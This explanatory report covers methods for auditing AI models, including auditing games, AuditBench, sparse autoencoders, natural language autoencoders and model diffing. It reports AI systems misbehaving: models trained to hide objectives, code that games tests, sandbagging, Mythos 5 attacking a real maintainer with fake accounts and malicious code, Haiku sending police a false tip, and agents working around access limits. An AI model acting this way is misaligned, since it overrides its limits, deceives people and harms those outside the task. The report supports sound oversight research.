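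These later tests suggest that the SAE revealed a connection inside the model between its odd habits and what it had learned about reward models. But the researchers already knew the answer when they ran the tests. The only blind evidence is that two teams with SAEs won and one team without them also won, faster than one of the SAE teams. Marks and colleagues conclude that SAEs can help an audit in principle, but say they would need more blind experiments to tell whether SAEs help in practice.

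#### Playing the game again

Human auditors can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers at Anthropic therefore gave the game to auditing agents, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent won 13% of the time, and it usually erred by settling on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and used another process to combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Semantic search and interpretability tools were both key to winning. The same project included an agent that looked for unspecified faults by holding hundreds of conversations at once. It found seven of ten planted behaviors but also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to read.

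Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on data that included the made-up documents, but failed with one trained without them. But an overseer has to choose an SAE's training data before she knows which documents matter.

Investigators can also get the secret from the model itself. In the original game, 11% of replies to Team 3's prefilled opening mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them. When Marks and colleagues had the model continue plain text about the assistant, without the chat format, 11.4% of its completions revealed important information about the flaws. They also had the model write the user's side of a conversation, where its training to keep the secret had less effect. The simulated user gave away information about the flaws in 1.2% of conversations, compared with 0.2% for the assistant. Adding random noise to the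 model's activations, a white-box method, raised the disclosure rate, but it stayed below 1%, far lower than the rates for prefilling and plain-text continuation, which are both simple black-box methods.

Having a model complete plain text or write the user's side of a conversation may not reveal its objective if it has had better secrecy training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the test model from Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. Both methods revealed the objective before the model was trained to resist confession, but failed almost every time afterwards.

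Even in an SAE trained on ordinary chats, one feature was active both when the replica exploited several different flaws, for example by adding a country's population in parentheses or recommending a movie, and when it read the made-up documents. In the original Llama model, though, the feature was mostly active on chemistry and technology, so no one would have suspected a problem from its label. The researchers did not run an auditing game on the replica, and they are unsure whether this feature would have helped a team win.

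### AuditBench

Results from four teams auditing one test model are too little evidence to rank auditing tools. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviors in four ways. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in certain situations, such as a bias toward Russia's interests in policy discussions. One behavior resembles the coding assistant's fault. Given an impossible programming problem, the model writes code that returns the answers the tests expect and presents it as a complete solution.

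Half of the models learned their behavior from 3,000 chats that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary chats. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents about a fictional model that behaves this way. Many confessed too easily to be useful tests. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for those trained on chats. The researchers therefore trained every model to keep its secret. Half of the models learned only to imitate answers from which another model had removed the confession (supervised training). The rest also learned from the original confessions as examples of what not to write, through a method called KTO, which made their secrets harder to uncover.

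The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in all 13 configurations and had one additional tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each configuration, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

Three of the black-box tools also came in a "scaffolded" version. The agent writes each prompt itself in the ordinary version, while in the scaffolded version a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent receives all the results at once.

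| What the agent had besides chat | Runs in which it found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded completion of plain text | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded sampling of the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of these three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

None of the five white-box tools did as well as the scaffolded black-box tools, and steering toward honesty did the most harm. The other four white-box tools were an SAE, steering toward confession, the logit lens (which shows the words that a middle layer would predict), and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about an activation).

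The agent had ten guesses, so its 58% success rate overstates how useful it would be to an overseer. In a real audit, the overseer would receive up to ten suspected faults and have to find out which, if any, was real.

#### The ranking depends on how the model was trained

Averages over all 56 models hide large differences. The next table compares the average of the five white-box tools with plain chat.

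| How the model learned the behavior | Secrecy training | White-box tools compared with plain chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Chats | Supervised | Within one point |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Chats | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

Over all four kinds of model, the gains and losses from white-box tools almost exactly cancel out, though an auditor who tested them only on the first kind would conclude that they help.

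The success of the best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, depends even more on the training. It found the behavior in 86.6% of runs on the models trained with documents and supervised secrecy training, and in 82.6% on those trained with documents and KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on chats. This makes sense because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own fault is likely to write something similar when it continues a plain text.

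The choice of tool hardly mattered on the hardest models, which learned from chats and had KTO secrecy training. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat on these models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which kind of test model is most like a future model with a real fault. But the models trained on documents seem less likely to be a good match. If a coding assistant learned to disable checks because its training rewarded passing builds, it would not have learned this from documents describing the behavior. Its training data would look more like the chats, so the lower success rates are probably the better guide.

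#### Two behaviors that plain chat missed

The SAE helped the agent find one planted behavior, skepticism toward AI regulation, which the model expressed only when discussing specific laws. On the version with documents and supervised secrecy training, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE. The SAE's list included features for AI governance and for criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy and noticed that the model opposed regulation of AI in particular.

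The list of SAE features helped with discovery as it should, by giving the agent a reason to ask about regulation. But activation oracles raised the count to 14 of 16, and two black-box tools, scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, each raised it to 15, so the black-box tools supplied the hint more reliably than the SAE did.

Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Plain chat rarely revealed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. In scaffolded sampling of the user's messages, the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, and it often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then introduced itself as staff of various AI companies and compared the answers. With this method, it found the fault in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version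 trained on chats. Both versions had supervised secrecy training.

The white-box tools probably failed here because of their inputs. The SAE, the logit lens and the oracles all read activations from a fixed set of 50 general questions about the model. If none of those questions came from an Anthropic employee, nothing in them would have activated whatever drives the flattery. User sampling worked because it produced that kind of input.

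### Evidence that the agent didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. A grader checked whether the tools' output contained strong evidence of the planted behavior. Some tools that passed did not help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When it had prefilling, it often wrote an opening that the model would have produced anyway. This poor use of tools explains much of the advantage of scaffolding, which makes up for an agent that is bad at writing varied prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the difference may shrink with more capable agents.

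Petri's summaries caused a different problem. For each model, the researchers ran Petri's 106 standard seeds three times and kept the 50 transcripts that a judge had scored highest for worrying or bizarre behavior. The agent could read summaries of all 50 and open any transcript in full. A very similar reading list helped Sam Bowman identify the saboteurs in the audit by Treutlein and colleagues. But agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it. In half of these runs, they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which the chat-only agents almost never raised.

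The summaries had mixed effects. In 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, agents found a habit of deferring to users who are wrong, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 for chat alone. Petri's seeds are mostly about opportunities for serious sabotage, so the summaries were a poor guide to a model that withholds information from people who might hurt animals. An overseer who uses such summaries could have some agents work without them, so that a narrow set of seeds does not limit what every agent looks for.

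Steering models toward honesty misled agents more directly. The steered models often generated confessions to faults they did not have, and the agents spent their time following these up.

Agents sometimes had good evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis from it. For the model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model was writing the expected answers into its code. Agents also misread case-based evidence. Petri's summaries of a model that grows steadily more peppy clearly described its rising enthusiasm, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

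### Natural language autoencoders without the training data

White-box methods later had a clearer success with the hidden-objective model. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an NLA, which describes activations in ordinary English. They trained both the NLA and an SAE on general text that excluded the made-up documents. In some runs, the agents also had no access to the model's training data, which had been essential for winning the original game.

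The auditing agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it did not know about the original paper. A grader, Claude Opus 4.6, counted a report as a win if it established that the model knew that its reward-model flaws were a documented phenomenon. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

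In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then applied the NLA to the whole response. Some of the resulting descriptions presented the chocolate as an example of known reward-model biases. These descriptions came most often from the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply. Agents that used the SAE could list the model's habits but not explain them, because the SAE's dictionary had no feature for reward-model bias.

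A success rate of one in seven or eight is low, but an overseer can easily run an agent more than once. If the runs were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 72–80% of the time with an NLA and at most 26% of the time without one. The overseer would still have to recognize which of the ten reports was right.

The agents with training data complicate the picture:

- With all of the training data, NLAs also raised the success rate.
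- With only the pretraining texts, which included the made-up documents, agents did better than with all of the data. A simple search was enough, and the NLA added nothing. Agents that also had the later training data tended to look there first, where the documents were not.
- SAEs did not reliably help in any configuration.

The NLA's success comes with several caveats. The NLA started as a copy of the test model, so it had indirectly learned from the made-up documents even though its own training data left them out. This advantage is legitimate, since an overseer with access to the weights could do the same, but it means the NLA didn't work from the activations alone. The choice of layer also mattered, as NLAs trained on a later layer named particular habits but never mentioned reward models. The researchers had adjusted the grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from inside the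 model, because the earlier rubric undervalued it, and they matched the new one to their own judgment of 22 reports. The NLA also helped agents explain the habits they had found but did not significantly help them find more.

Results on a different task were less favorable. Anthropic tested whether interpretability tools help an agent judge claims that some feature of a prompt caused a model's behavior. Agents given any of the three tools, which included NLAs and SAEs, did no better than agents given only the transcript. This held for two target models and for agents from three model families. The NLA helped in some cases. In one, it showed that a model was probably generating a random number between a minimum and a maximum, which helped the agent see that misleading parameter names had caused an error. In other cases, the tools missed the relevant information or misled the agent.

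These findings are compatible. In the hidden-objective game, the model's outputs showed odd habits but almost never the reason for them, so an agent without training data had little other evidence. When the transcript already contains most of the relevant evidence, a tool that is sometimes wrong adds less. An overseer who wants to know whether the coding assistant disabled a check should read the transcript, but an NLA may be worth using if she wants to know why.

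### Comparing two models

An overseer often has an older model that she trusts and a new one that she doesn't. She can look for differences between them instead of looking for faults in the new model alone. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of doing this. In both, the two models answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat.

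The simpler method uses cases. A language model describes the differences between the answers in each pair, and a program groups similar descriptions. A language model then summarizes each group in a sentence such as "Model A gives more dangerous advice". The other method uses features. It runs all of the answers through a separate model with an SAE and picks out the features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Both methods are black-box because neither uses activations from the models being compared.

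A judge then checks each proposed difference on 500 new pairs of answers, which gives two scores:

frequency = (pairs in which the difference appears) / (all pairs)

accuracy = (pairs in which it appears in the predicted direction) / (pairs in which it appears)

Overall, the two methods did about equally well on both scores. Both found that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. The simpler method identified this directly, while the SAE method described overconfident, oversimplified solutions. Only the simpler method detected that the model's answers had shortened from an average of 496 tokens to 68. When the researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler method found that one used more tables, while the SAE method found more of the characters that make up a table.

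Both methods missed the fault in a model that secretly assumed its user was a woman. They found shorter answers and occasional garbled text, which were real side effects of the training but unrelated to the planted fault. Few of the WildChat prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and the model rarely showed it even on those. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption. In separate auditing games, black-box access was also not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on tests than they could.

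The harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but appeared in only 17 of the 500 pairs (3.4%). That is still 340 times the rate of disabled checks in the coding assistant (1 in 10,000). At that lower rate, a set of 1,000 prompts would have less than a 10% chance of including even one instance, and a method that groups recurring differences needs several.

### What planted faults can't show

Most of the planted behaviors are easy to trigger once an auditor finds the right situation. To confirm that their training had worked, Sheshadri and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios to bring out each behavior and measured the share of responses that showed it. This is a sensible way to test for a behavior, but it favors faults that appear often in those scenarios.

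The coding assistant, by contrast, disables a check in only 1 in 1,000 of the sessions in which a check fails. If an agent correctly guessed that it should test failing checks and used a scaffolded tool to run 100 varied scenarios with one, it would have about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. Ten such batches would raise the chance to 63%, but the agent might reasonably give up after the first. (AuditBench's scaffolded tools also cut each response off after 128 tokens, which is too short for most coding sessions.) A high score on AuditBench therefore shows that an agent can find the right situation, but it is little evidence that the agent would keep testing a situation that nearly always looks harmless.

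The training that plants a fault may also make it too easy to find. Fine-tuning on a large body of text about one topic changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this could make their models easier to audit than models whose faults developed more diffusely. Mixing ordinary text into the training data seems to remove most of this trace. Marks and colleagues have a similar concern about their auditing game, because a small set of training documents explicitly described the model's fault. A company that searched its own training data to learn why its model disables checks might find only thousands of unremarkable coding sessions.

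The models' secrecy is also artificial. The researchers expected auditors to ask certain kinds of questions and directly trained the models to hide their faults when asked them. The models could therefore be more secretive than one with an accidental fault, which may have no tendency to hide it, or less secretive than a capable model that deliberately conceals its aims.

The first set of AuditBench models also had a fault that nobody had planted. While checking the models' quality, Sheshadri and colleagues had a grader scan 11,060 transcripts for strange behavior other than the planted kind. In 2,240 of them, about 20%, the model finished its answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. Almost all of these came from models trained with KTO. The researchers traced the problem to a bug that had put a user's message in place of the assistant's answer in about 11% of the KTO training pairs.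 They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment.

A grader reading cases with a broad instruction found a real, unsuspected fault, at a rate of one transcript in five. The same scan flagged other odd behaviors. The researchers tried to reproduce them with about 17,000 new samples, saw them less than 1% of the time, and decided that they might be chance outputs rather than real side effects. A behavior that occurs once in 10,000 samples would appear only once or twice in 17,000, too rarely to tell a real side effect from chance.

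## How do investigators use cases and features together?

A strange transcript usually has several possible explanations, and internal features can help an investigator choose between them. The work tends to follow the same sequence:

1. Someone notices a strange case.
2. The features active in that case suggest a cause.
3. The investigators alter the case, run it again, and check whether the behavior changes as that cause would predict.
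4. They look for confirmation in the training data, or intervene on the model's activations.

Suppose an overseer opens one of the coding assistant's bad sessions and finds that a feature for urgent deadlines was unusually active. She deletes the user's deadline and replays the session. In the earlier example, this cut the rate of disabled checks from 30% to 6%. With ten replays of each version, she would expect about three disabled checks with the deadline and one without it, a difference that could easily be chance. With 50 replays of each, she would expect 15 and three, which is much more convincing. She could then search the training data for examples that rewarded a passing build under time pressure, or subtract the feature's direction and see whether the assistant leaves the check alone.

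### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a transcript in which the user wrote entirely in English and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian.

The researchers used an NLA to investigate why a model had replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" had appeared. The researchers then changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. Someone with only the transcript would probably have concluded that the word "vodka" caused the Russian reply.

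According to the descriptions, the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The researchers checked five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, by counting how often each language appeared in the descriptions. The language of the eventual reply came up persistently, well before the model began writing in it. Other foreign languages hardly came up, so the NLA was not mentioning languages at random.

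On their own, the descriptions could have misled the researchers too. They suggested a model that jumps to conclusions about people, and someone might have responded by training it to make fewer assumptions about users. But the fixation often began before the prompt contained any plausible clue, and the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. If somebody had translated Russian prompts into English but left the responses in Russian, a model trained on many such pairs would learn to look for traces of a hidden native language. The researchers later found training data of this kind.

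This is good evidence, because the investigators had predicted an unusual kind of error before they found it, but it doesn't prove that those examples caused the behavior. Removing the examples and retraining the model would test that directly.

### An answer of 491

Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.6 also found that the model sometimes ignored surprising tool outputs. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Its system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but told it to report results accurately.

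The rigged tool made the fault visible. If the tool had worked, both numbers would have been 491, and nobody could have told which one the model was reporting.

An overseer who checked only the final answer would have seen nothing wrong, even with the rigged tool, because 491 is correct. One who read the whole transcript might have decided that the model had lied about a result the user couldn't see. The NLA's descriptions suggested a more ordinary explanation, that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later relied on that answer instead of the tool's.

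Some descriptions also referred to deception, and by themselves they would have supported the theory that the model lied. But they appeared only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer, not at earlier tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive.

The investigators checked the arithmetic part of this account with an attribution graph. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the problem. The early answer and the tool's result both influenced the final answer, but the early answer had more influence. So the model had not simply overlooked the tool's output.

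The graph estimates causal effects from gradients, without changing anything in the model. A stronger test would suppress the features for "ends in 91" and check whether the model then reports 492. The evidence about intent is even weaker, because an NLA recovers only part of an activation and could miss a plan to deceive.

In either case, the user received a false account of what the tool returned, but the remedy depends on the cause. Training a model not to lie might do little if the problem is that its own early answer outweighs the tool's. Favoring its own answer would also do more harm when the model's arithmetic is wrong and the tool is right.

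### Replaying a security incident

The most elaborate recent investigation of this kind concerns a July 2026 security incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into the software project of someone unconnected with the test and used fake accounts to press for its approval, but the attempt failed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the instructions for some of the challenges mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits.

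Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it attacked them because it thought they were simulated, correcting that mistake should have stopped it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident with different information.

Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in, so the model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona" and "sim", and made versions with 0 to 16 added clarifications. These suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. With each version, the researchers let the model continue for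 up to 50 turns and separately asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the task. Another model simulated the tools' responses during the continuations so that nothing reached the internet.

Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Given all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. (If its true rate were below about 88%, this result would have had less than a 5% chance.) The researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, and it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

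The added facts changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did, which is hard to explain if it attacked mainly because it was mistaken about the facts. The explicit prohibition did change its conduct, though not reliably. The replays can't show which fact affected its answers most, because the researchers added the clarifications in random combinations. To find out, they would have to change one fact at a time.

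The reasons Mythos 5 gave were also one-sided. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the project was bait, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models used these arguments less, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favored conclusions that let the model finish its task.

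A weakness of comparing a model's answers with its actions is that the result depends on the question asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in three models.

#### The dispute over newer models

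Anthropic's parallel study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), was published the same day, October 23, and reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, both organizations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models behaved much better, but they differ on why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognized the tests.

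AISI's doubt comes from a larger experiment with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. But the possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's transcripts, and it came up far more often in those of the newer Anthropic models.

Internal features could help settle this. If researchers subtracted the direction for "this is a test" from Opus 5.5's activations and the model still refused to attack, better training would be the more likely explanation. AISI's analysis instead relies on the models' written reasoning and answers to questions. Järviniemi and colleagues list this as a limitation because both come from the model under investigation and are hard to verify.

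#### What activations added

Anthropic looked at activations in its September assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In July, the company described three of them as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that the internet was a simulation. Anthropic now considers that account too confident because it rested "solely on what Claude said it believed".

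Most of the evidence behind the change of mind came from altered cases. In one experiment, the researchers showed single tool outputs from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the attack. In another, they edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its activations added a little evidence, "weakly" suggesting that its statements were sometimes inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state.

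Replays also corrected the impression left by single transcripts of two other models. An internal research model had stopped its attack as soon as it realized that the target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the runs when Anthropic replayed the episode, so its restraint may have been luck rather than good judgment. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company it knew to be real, but it attacked much less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

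Anthropic was less successful in tracing the biased reasoning to a cause in training than it was with the Russian replies, and found no single source. It found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which is useful for fixing the fault but doesn't establish where it came from.

### Oversight by published cases

Outsiders can't run experiments on activations they have no access to, but they can read cases. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a set of them in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report groups the behavior into four kinds:

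- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token
- using link shorteners to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic says that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than its cybersecurity incidents.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a made-up tip about an unsolved killing. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

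With that much context, a reader can see that the instructions had a gap and that a sensible person would not have needed the missing rule. The case could also serve as a precedent for later ones, and the people affected could respond to it. Philadelphia police confirmed that the tip had arrived in July and that their system had flagged it as spam, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A police department would probably not respond that way to an average misalignment score or a list of SAE features.

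Published cases, like court decisions, are biased because somebody chose them, so they can't show how often Claude does such things. Anthropic also withheld some details and the names of the organizations, partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems, which leaves outsiders less able to check its account. But for the worst incident in its September assessment, it released the transcript of Mythos 5's run so that other researchers could do their own analysis.

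### Using features to choose and annotate cases

In the investigations above, investigators started with a case and used features to help explain it. Researchers in explainable AI have also started with features, using them to decide which examples to show people and which parts of each example to point out.

*Advancing Post Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) introduced a way to combine cases and features when explaining image classifiers. The method picks out several important parts of the picture being classified and links each to a similar part of a training image. In a user study with ambiguous ImageNet pictures, the highlighted examples made people's sense of whether the classifier was correct more accurate, while the same examples without highlights did not.

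Features can also change which examples a search returns. Describe each session by features *xⱼ*, give each feature a weight *wⱼ* according to its importance, and measure the distance between two sessions as

*d*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *wⱼ* |*xⱼ* − *yⱼ*|.

An investigator might search for the session most similar to one in which the coding assistant disabled a check. An ordinary bug fix in the same project differs from that session in one feature, the disabled check. Another session with a disabled check differs in three: language, project and error message. If every feature has a weight of 1, the distances are 1 and 3, and the search returns the bug fix. If the disabled check has a weight of 10 instead, the distances are 10 and 3, and the search returns the other session with a disabled check.

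*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection* (2025) selects examples that represent their class well, using the importance of features both to the prediction and to the model overall. In its study, 98 non-experts judged a classifier's readings of characters in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Participants who saw these examples identified the classifier's errors better and worked faster than those who saw ordinary nearest neighbors, and they still accepted its correct answers at a suitable rate. Their trust in the system did not improve to match their performance.

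*Comparables XAI* (2026) borrows a method from property valuation. An appraiser starts with the sale price of a similar house and adjusts it for each difference. If that house sold for $400,000, and the house being valued has a smaller garden (−$25,000) and a newer kitchen (+$10,000), the estimate is $385,000. The explanation shows such adjustments one at a time, based on how the AI's own estimate changes at each step. In the user study, people were more accurate with these adjusted examples than with unadjusted examples, examples with simpler linear adjustments, or a linear model alone.

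These results are better than those in the bird study by Casolin and colleagues, where people abandoned correct answers most often when they saw highlighted examples. One likely reason is that the highlighted pictures showed the species the AI had suggested, even when the AI was wrong. Choosing better examples, or showing how a difference changes the answer, gives people something to check. But all of these studies used images or tables, and none asked people to find a rare fault in a long transcript.

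The weights also depend on which features the overseer has. If it has no feature for disabled checks, the search returns the bug fix again.

### Does a combined method inherit both weaknesses?

That last problem leads to an objection to combining cases and features at all. A method that depends on both might miss more than either alone, because feature-led searches miss anything that has no feature and case-led searches miss anything that never occurred.

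Whether it does depends on how the investigator combines them. Suppose a search through cases has a 30% chance of finding a particular fault and a search through features has a 20% chance, and suppose the two succeed or fail independently. If either can start an investigation, the chance of finding the fault is

1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%.

If the investigator pursues only what both searches turn up, the chance is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%.

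Both investigations of Opus 4.6 began with a case. Features helped explain the Russian reply and the answer of 491, but nobody would have looked at the features if the transcripts had seemed normal. Using features only to explain known cases is no better for finding faults than reading cases alone. An overseer will find faults that reading cases would miss only if she also searches the features without starting from a case, and reads the sessions where an unexpected feature is active.

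Even then, 44% is optimistic because the two searches are not independent. If the coding assistant's replayed sessions contain no disabled check, reading them won't reveal one, and features can help only if something related to the fault is active in ordinary sessions. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of the incidents described in its September assessment. The company's tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality, so it had no transcripts or activations from that situation.

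Once investigators have one case, they can create some of the missing ones. AISI based its 100 scenarios on its own incident and found that several other models would attempt similar attacks. But such scenarios stay close to the original fault, and a model may recognize that they are artificial. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its behavior there hard to interpret.

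The objection is much weaker when investigators already know the fault and are looking for its cause. Each method can then correct the other. The NLA's descriptions and a test with one word changed ruled out vodka as the cause of the Russian reply, and the position of the references to deception counted against the theory that Opus 4.6 had planned a lie. Different feature methods can also miss different things, as the SAE and the NLA did in the hidden-objective game.

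Using cases and features together works only if the sources of evidence can fail independently. For its September assessment, Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because, based on that reasoning, they classified the environment as simulated. An investigator with the model's reasoning, its later answers and the monitor's verdict would have had three pieces of evidence that all depended on the model's own account. The replays were more informative because they showed whether the model continued the attack.
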